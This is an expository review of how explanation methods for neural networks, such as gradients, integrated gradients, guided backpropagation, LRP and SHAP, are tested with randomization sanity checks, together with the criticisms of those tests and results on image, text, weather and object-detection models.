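# Testing explanation methods in explainable AI: sanity checks, stability and adversarial robustness

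## What explanation methods produce and why they need testing

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. A modern image classifier contains millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell from them why it labelled a particular photograph "gazelle". An explanation method takes a model and an input and returns an account of the model's output. Most widely used methods return an attribution, which scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a patient's record) for its contribution to the output. For images, software usually draws the attribution as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

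Such maps can be useful. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a classifier on search-engine pictures to tell doctors from nurses, but its test accuracy was only 82%. Their saliency maps showed that the model relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of doctors were men and 93% of nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

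A map can also look just as convincing while carrying no information about what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a popular method, guided backpropagation, to draw a map for a network that estimates children's age from skeletal X-rays. They then replaced every weight in the network with a random number and drew the map again. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. The random network has learned nothing about bones, so the map cannot show how the trained one estimates age. An edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, gives similar pictures.

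A doctor who saw only the first map would have no way to notice, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. A hospital can check a prediction against the eventual diagnosis, but it has no record of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that an input with d features has d unknown scores and only one output to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Deleting the high-scoring pixels to see whether the output falls is not a reliable test, because the output may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could think of no empirical evaluation that distinguished this kind of artifact from a fault in the model or in the attribution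 method.

### How the main methods work

Write f(x) for the score that a model gives to one class on input x, and xᵢ for feature i of that input. The simplest attribution is the **gradient**:

∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. Its main weakness is that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before x = 1. The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there gives the only feature an importance score of zero.

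**Gradient times input** multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature's weight times its value, which is exactly what that feature adds to the score. On images, this multiplication can hide pixels that matter. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if software codes black as zero, the explanation can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it.

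**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any features, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. In the flat example above, with a baseline of zero, the method gives x a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, because each score is a share of a definite total.

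**SmoothGrad** averages the gradients of n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define SmoothGrad as the average of the gradients' absolute values, whereas the original method averages the signed gradients. They note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

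**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass that computes a network's gradient, in which a signal travels from the output back through each layer. At a ReLU, the ordinary backward pass blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, designed the method to produce sharper pictures, and they say that the result is not a true gradient. Because it blocks negative signals, the method cannot identify features that count against a class.

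**Grad-CAM** works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of grids Aₖ, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight αₖ, the gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, averaged over all its positions. The map is then

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, this grid is only 14 by 14 cells, so it has to be stretched to cover the image. The outer ReLU discards evidence against the class. A variant, guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

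**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output score and hands it back one layer at a time, and each neuron j divides its share Rⱼ among the neurons that fed it. A common version is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ ± ε)

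Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and ε is a small number with the same sign as the sum it is added to, which keeps the denominator away from zero. Apart from what ε absorbs, the shares in every layer add up to the output score. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies this conservation principle to words. Positive scores are evidence for the class and negative scores are evidence against it; *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* colours them red and blue on tissue images. For ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each layer), the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input.

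The two remaining methods can treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. **LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), samples altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The fitting adds its own uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

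**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features to the input in every possible order and averages the change in output that feature i makes when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations, so for most models, software estimates the sum by sampling. Defining "absent" is harder. One option is to fill in missing features from a baseline or from other records, which can create combinations that never occur in real data. The other is to average over values that are realistic given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two options generally agree only when the features are statistically independent,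 which is rare in real data.

### One input, several answers

Explanation methods can disagree even on a function of two features, such as f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
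| Integrated gradients, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3, and the gradient with respect to x₂ is 2. Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output. Integrated gradients from zero gives x₁ a score of 2 · ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3 and x₂ a score of 3 · ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3. Of the three gradient-based methods, only integrated gradients gives scores that sum to the output.

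Each of these rows is computed correctly. The gradient ranks x₁ first because a small change to x₁ would change the output more than the same change to x₂. Integrated gradients splits the output of 6 evenly because neither feature produces any output without the other. With the baseline changed to (2, 0), x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so x₂ gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the same function to argue that disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share a baseline and a definition of absence.

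Two methods can use the same baseline and both satisfy completeness, yet give different attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

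When several answers can be mathematically sound, the one that looks right is not necessarily the most faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that model highlights the snow, which most people would find odd. A map that outlines the animal would be more plausible, but it would misrepresent what the model relied on.

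Evaluations that compare a map with a box a person has drawn around the object have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. This kind of evaluation counts the leaf pixels as errors, although the network may well use the leaf to recognise the butterfly.

Some methods earned their early reputation because their explanations looked plausible. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they looked through 200 random images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient on that criterion. But Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle in a plain gradient map might be faithful, since the scattered pixels could be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner map would be less accurate.

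Researchers have therefore turned to properties that they can test without knowing the correct explanation in general. Four questions cover most of this work:

- Does the explanation depend on the model, or does it stay the same when the learned weights are gone?
- Does the method find a known answer when researchers have arranged the data or the model so that they know which features matter?
- Does the explanation hold still when the input, the random seed or the trained model changes slightly?
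- Can someone manipulate the explanation on purpose while the model's predictions stay much the same?

Some of these tests are sanity checks, minimum requirements that a usable method must meet. Passing one does not prove a method good.

### Measuring how similar two explanations are

Most of these tests compare one explanation with another, for example before and after a change, so the result depends on the similarity measure. Rank correlation, which here always means Spearman's, compares the order in which two explanations rank the features and ignores the scores themselves. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Correlations between real methods can be low. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Selvaraju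 and colleagues compared maps with the effect of covering up patches of the image. Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 was higher than guided backpropagation's 0.168, but still weak.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. It suits readers who look only at the brightest part of a map, and it ignores the remaining features and the order within the top k. Some overlap occurs by chance. For example, two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image share about 2% of their pixels on average.

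SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two explanation maps as images. It slides a small window over both maps, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and averages the results. Scrambling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave rank correlation unchanged but would alter SSIM, which depends on how neighboring pixels are arranged. Noise in a map can also lower SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 images against random noise. Rank correlation and SSIM both averaged within 0.001 of zero, so a high value indicates shared structure. That structure may still come from the image instead of the model, especially for methods that multiply by the input.

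Before comparing explanations, researchers must decide how to treat negative scores. Many saliency maps show absolute values. For images, Smilkov and colleagues explain that a white ball on a dark background gives positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. But taking absolute values discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Suppose that three features have scores of 3, −2 and 1, and that after a change to the model the scores are −3, 2 and −1. The signed rank correlation is −1, which indicates a complete reversal, but with absolute values it is 1, the same as if the scores had not changed. Adebayo and colleagues report rank correlation both ways, and for some methods the two versions lead to opposite conclusions.

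## Randomization tests: does the explanation depend on the model?

The X-ray maps in the introduction come from one of two tests that Adebayo and colleagues devised to check whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. The model randomization test scrambles the network's weights, and the label randomization test scrambles its training labels.

### How the two tests work

The model randomization test starts with a trained network and a fixed set of images. The tester computes an explanation for each image, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, computes the explanations again and measures how similar the two sets are. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier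 trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to isolate how much the explanation depends on each layer.

For the label randomization test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training set, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network with the same architecture. Shuffled labels leave no real pattern to learn, but a large network can still memorize them. To ensure that each network had fitted its shuffled training set, the researchers trained it to over 95% accuracy on that set. Its accuracy on new images stayed at chance level. They then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. The experiments used images of handwritten digits from MNIST and small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST.

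A method that fails a randomization test is unsuitable for some tasks. Debugging a network requires a map that changes when the network breaks, and a map that stays the same after every learned weight is randomized will not reveal a smaller fault. Similarly, if a method's explanations of CT scans stayed the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would not show how a scan relates to its diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues add that such a map may still carry some information about the network's architecture, which randomization leaves intact.

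A linear function, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, can illustrate the model test. Suppose that training gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and randomization changes them to −0.5 and 2. The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so it changes from (3, −1) to (−0.5, 2) and passes the test. For the input (2, 0), gradient times input changes from (6, 0) to (−1, 0). The second score stays zero whatever the weights are, because x₂ is zero. In an image of a white digit on a black background, most pixels are zero too, so the digit's shape stays visible in the explanation however much the weights change.

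### The 2018 results

| Method | After randomizing the weights | After shuffling the labels | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected | Passed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Map still looked like the input; signed rank correlation fell to about zero | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible | Mixed |
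| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit | Failed |

The results depended heavily on the similarity measure. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still recognizable in the integrated gradients maps. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the rank correlation of signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The linear example shows why this can happen. The input limits where large scores can appear, while the weights determine their signs. To check this, the researchers multiplied images by random numbers in place of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

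They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a model nor training data, so it would fail both tests, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that resembled it most, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization. When the researchers blanked out everything in an image except its edges, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced much the same maps as before. People usually expect the evidence to be at an object's outline, so they can easily mistake edges for an explanation.

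Some of this resemblance comes from convolution. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across an image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine units around that pixel are active. In a uniform region the pattern of active units is the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge visible in the map even if the filter is random.

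### Why guided backpropagation fails

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in blocking negative signals on the way back through the network. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that this change makes the method approximately reproduce the input image in a random network with enough filters.

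Their simplest case is a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. Each filter covers a small patch of the image. For a patch y and a class k, the patch's contribution to the guided backpropagation map is, apart from scaling,

Σᵢ max(Vᵢₖ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0]

Here wᵢ is filter i, Vᵢₖ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to class k, and the last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it does not. The filters that respond all point partly in the direction of y. Their components in other directions are random and cancel out when there are many filters. Blocking negative signals leaves only positive coefficients, so the components along y add up and the sum looks like the patch. Reassembling the patches gives approximately the original image.

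The map is the same for every class k because the positive coefficients average to the same value for each class. With the plain gradient, the coefficients Vᵢₖ are negative as often as they are positive, so the filters cancel in all directions and the map is random noise. This is why the plain gradient passes the test.

The recovery also depends on small filters, because reproducing a small patch takes fewer of them. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1 for 3 by 3 colour patches. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognizable picture of a tabby cat. A random network in which every hidden unit connects to every pixel gave only noise, even with 4,096 hidden units.

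In a trained network, the filters are no longer random, and they drop some patches, such as those without edges. Guided backpropagation then recovers only part of the image, which makes the map look selective, but the selection happens mostly in the convolutional layers and hardly depends on the class. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the map looked almost the same whether the final fully connected layers were trained or random. Nie and colleagues also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that made the network label it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map barely did.

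The 2018 result needs correcting for early layers. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation stayed almost unchanged whichever layer they randomized, but Nie and colleagues found that randomizing only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 made the map blurry. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers changed. The bug may also have affected the X-ray maps, which came from a network with every layer randomized. The insensitivity to later layers still holds, since Sixt and colleagues reproduced it in their own experiments.

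Sixt and colleagues also found this failure in many related methods that use their own backward rule instead of the gradient, including Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation backpropagation and several common versions of LRP. The only such method to pass was DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on a reference input. They trace most of the failures to rules that pass back only positive contributions. Under such a rule, each step back through a layer multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long chain of these matrices pushes almost every starting vector towards the same direction.

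A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that each layer splits relevance between two neurons using the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Two classes that start with opposite relevance end up nearly the same after three layers:

| | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.504, 0.496) |
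| Class B | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.496, 0.504) |

The last layer determines the network's answer, but with some explanation methods, its signal can do little more than rescale the map by the time it reaches the pixels. On 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods with this problem and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed in the same way. The basic version of LRP also avoids the problem, since in ordinary ReLU networks it is equivalent to gradient times input.

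*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more charitable interpretation of these maps. It argues that they represent the input information the network uses in its decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores. If so, the maps would be useful for some purposes but would not be attributions in the usual sense. Sarpong and Commey still list guided backpropagation as their example of a sanity-check failure.

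### Integrated gradients on other models

The 2018 verdict on integrated gradients has proved less general than it first seemed. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the method's multiplier, which is the input minus the baseline (x − x′). On an Inception image classifier, the maps then looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the standard version. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized. These results confirm that the multiplier causes much of the maps' lingering resemblance to the image.

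They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Integrated gradients, which had given mixed results on photographs, clearly passed on text. The scores from both versions changed as soon as the researchers randomized the model, and their similarity to the original scores was typically close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, and unlike a photograph, the list has no visible outline that could survive in the map.

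Two studies from 2026 extended the test to weather forecasting. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that represents the atmosphere as a network of connected points. The researchers randomized all its weights at once, using five random seeds. They also compared the random models' explanations with each other, a control that the original test lacked. Because the random models share an architecture and an input, this comparison indicates how much similarity those two factors produce on their own. With integrated gradients, the random models' explanations were more similar to each other than to the trained model's, both on 50 randomly chosen forecasts and on 50 with especially large errors. Gradient times input showed similar sensitivity to randomization on both sets.

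Lucatelli and colleagues also had to change the similarity measure. A forecast for one place depends mostly on nearby points, so nearly all the scores in an explanation are close to zero. These near-zero scores would have inflated the rank correlation, so the researchers used Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves. The spatial pattern of the explanations was almost uncorrelated with the input, but the explanations' ranking of whole variables, such as temperature and humidity, partly followed the size of the inputs.

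In *GeoXplain* (2026), Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues ran the test on Aurora, a large weather model from Microsoft, using three forecasts and five random seeds. The maps from integrated gradients, RISE and ViT-CX became nearly uniform in all 15 runs. RISE and ViT-CX cover up parts of the input and measure how the forecast changes. The plain gradient map became nearly uniform in 10 runs and kept only negligible structure in the other five.

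This counts as a pass, but it was easy to achieve, because such flat gradients suggest that the randomized Aurora hardly responded to its input. If so, any method that uses the model should produce a flat map. The result rules out maps that come only from the preprocessing or the plotting software, but it is weak evidence of which method is more faithful. Koprolin and colleagues themselves describe passing as necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

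### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the model randomization test to three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They scored the maps of 15 images by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomized detector's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. The maximum score is 7, and higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

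| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The SmoothGrad versions got the same scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Guided backpropagation got the full score on EfficientDet-D0 because it changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and this detector has none, so the method behaves like the plain gradient. This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, who attribute the method's failure to blocking negative signals at the ReLUs.

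Randomizing the weights of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. This pattern raised SSIM because it recurred from map to map, even though its centre moved. The study is also loose about what counts as passing. In one passage, Padmanabhan and colleagues count every method as passing because all the maps changed to some extent, but in their conclusion only EfficientDet-D0 passes. They also ran the label randomization test on an SSD detector trained to find marine debris in sonar images. No method failed, although for some objects the maps differed only in intensity and texture. The ranking of detectors is tentative because it rests on 15 images and scores assigned by eye.

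### SplitLRP

New methods still fail randomization tests. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights, then explain the rewritten version. One of their methods, SplitLRP, applies LRP to this version. They randomized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, which turn visual features into a class, and compared the maps before and after. The table also includes deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation that blocks negative signals during the backward pass but ignores which units were active.

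| Method | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.274 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.62 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order after the network had lost the layers that choose the class. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make the signal grow so much as it travels backward that changes in the last layers hardly matter. Sixt and colleagues had found something similar for rules that pass back only positive contributions. Two related methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, rescale the backward signal to prevent this growth, and their rank correlations were much lower, between 0.10 and 0.73.

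SplitLRP had done well on a test of plausibility, with its highest-scoring pixel falling inside the labelled object in up to 87% of images, compared with 68% for the better of two standard LRP versions. Using SSIM alone could also have hidden the failure. By that measure, SplitLRP appears more sensitive to the lost weights than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or gradient times input, although its rank correlation is far higher than theirs. Zimmermann and Loho report both measures. They use the randomization test only as a complement to other evaluations, citing published criticism of randomizing from the output downwards.

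## What a pass or fail in a randomization test shows

The model randomization test drew criticism even before Adebayo and colleagues published its best-known version in October 2018. Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute whether the test measures that dependence, because the result also varies with how testers process the scores, which images they use, which layers they randomize and how noisy the maps are.

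### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that trained and random networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded in *A Note about*, defending integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. They traced the similarity to the paper's analysis, which took absolute values before computing the rank correlation and included pixels that score zero whatever the network has learned.

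With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to every black pixel, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, the black ones all tie for last place in the explanations of both the trained and the randomized model. Two lists that share zeros in 80% of their positions and have unrelated positive numbers in the rest have a rank correlation of about 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images to separate the two effects.

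| Comparison of trained and randomized network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same image by two sets of random numbers and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products, about the same as between the explanations for the trained and randomized networks.

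The October paper by Adebayo and colleagues took the signs of the scores into account, but the maps, which are what people usually look at, still looked alike. Sundararajan and Taly addressed this by drawing positive and negative scores separately. Parts of a handwritten 8 then flipped from positive to negative as more layers became random. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero, which an ordinary map doesn't show because the software rescales every map to the same brightness range.

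So the signed scores from integrated gradients pass the randomization test, but the usual plot of their absolute values can still mislead. Sundararajan and Taly agree that attribution maps need more careful visualization, and they do not claim to show that the method is trustworthy.

### Images with only one object

An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the image at all, its map may well highlight the digit, and a correct map for the trained network should highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similarity between the two maps is therefore not evidence against the explanation method. They suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where a photograph often shows one centred object.

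They describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses. Their corrected comparison averages over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a model trained on task t, M′ is a random model with the same architecture, and the last factor is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. The original test uses only one task, a natural one.

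For their partial-object task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. A whole digit can belong to this task or to ordinary digit recognition, so both tasks count in the formula. On whole digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

They also built tasks with two objects in each image. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture came from each of two groups of five classes, and the label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet-18 image classifier reached about 77% accuracy on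 these pairs. In both tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. The maps from a random network looked different.

Guided backpropagation therefore does respond to the model on some tasks. The evidence is a set of example maps, without measured similarities, and Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that a trained network's early layers would differ from a random network's. The result fits the theory of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation shows whatever parts of the image the trained convolutional filters let through. Early layers that have learned to ignore the baboon can remove it from the map even if the later layers have little influence on it.

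The objection also leaves a practical problem unsolved. Yona and Greenfeld accept that, on ordinary digits, the guided backpropagation map hardly differs between a trained and a random network, so a user cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything, even though it may highlight the right object. They also concede that if both methods pass the corrected test, the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

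### Noise

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report that occlusion tests and randomization tests ranked the same methods in opposite orders. In occlusion tests, which blur high-scoring regions and measure how far the class score falls, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In randomization tests, guided backpropagation did worse than all three. Binder and colleagues argue that the rankings differ partly because randomization tests give noisy explanations better scores.

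For a patch at the same position in two maps A and B, SSIM is

[(2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1)] · [(2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)]

The μ terms are the average scores in each patch, σA² and σB² are the variances, and σAB is the covariance, which measures how far the two patches vary together. C1 and C2 are small constants that depend on the range of the scores. The first factor is never larger than 1. If the patches are unrelated, σAB is zero, so SSIM is at most

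C2 / (σA² + σB² + C2)

If both patches have variances of 0.05 and C2 is 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.009. If the patches had a correlation of 0.5, SSIM could be as high as 0.50. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with no negative covariance, uncorrelated ones have the lowest expected SSIM in absolute terms. They prove similar results for rank correlation and the squared difference between normalized maps, so switching to either measure does not solve the problem.

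A program that ignored the model and drew fresh random numbers for every map would therefore get a near-perfect score. The plain gradient always gives the same map for the same network and image, but in deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so erratically that their statistics resemble noise. When similarity is low, the tester cannot tell how much of the change comes from losing the trained weights and how much comes from this noise.

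The control that Lucatelli and colleagues added in their weather study can help rule out noise as the only cause of a difference. If noise were the only cause, the random models' explanations would have differed from each other as much as they differed from the trained model's. They differed less from each other, so noise alone cannot explain why the trained model's explanation was different.

### What the lower layers preserve

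The usual test randomizes layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized model as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomized upper ones. If φ does not respond to a feature, g cannot respond to it either, so a faithful explanation should give that feature a score near zero both before and after randomization.

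Suppose a model has three input features and its lower layers compute only φ = x₁ − x₂. The gradient then has the form (a, −a, 0), whatever the upper layers do with φ. Randomizing the upper layers changes a, and perhaps its sign, but x₃ still scores zero. If the tester takes absolute values, the explanations before and after randomization rank the features identically and their rank correlation is 1, even though the gradient is correct for both models.

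Binder and colleagues observed something similar in VGG-16. They kept the network intact up to layer 12, randomized everything above it with five different seeds, and explained the output with LRP. The maps still highlighted facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, and still showed grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant. An explanation of layer 12 alone showed much the same pattern.

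Strongly active units in the last intact layer also tend to dominate after randomization. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, and all the units get random weights centred on zero. When the strong group's total contribution to the next neuron is positive, the theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group's total matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. The output may therefore change completely while the same regions of the image still influence it most.

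Skip connections preserve even more. A skip connection carries a signal around a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer affects only part of the output. Binder and colleagues approximate the result as

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomized weights and B does not depend on them. In ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, they randomized one layer near the output. The class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. In that case, a map that changed completely would have been the less faithful one.

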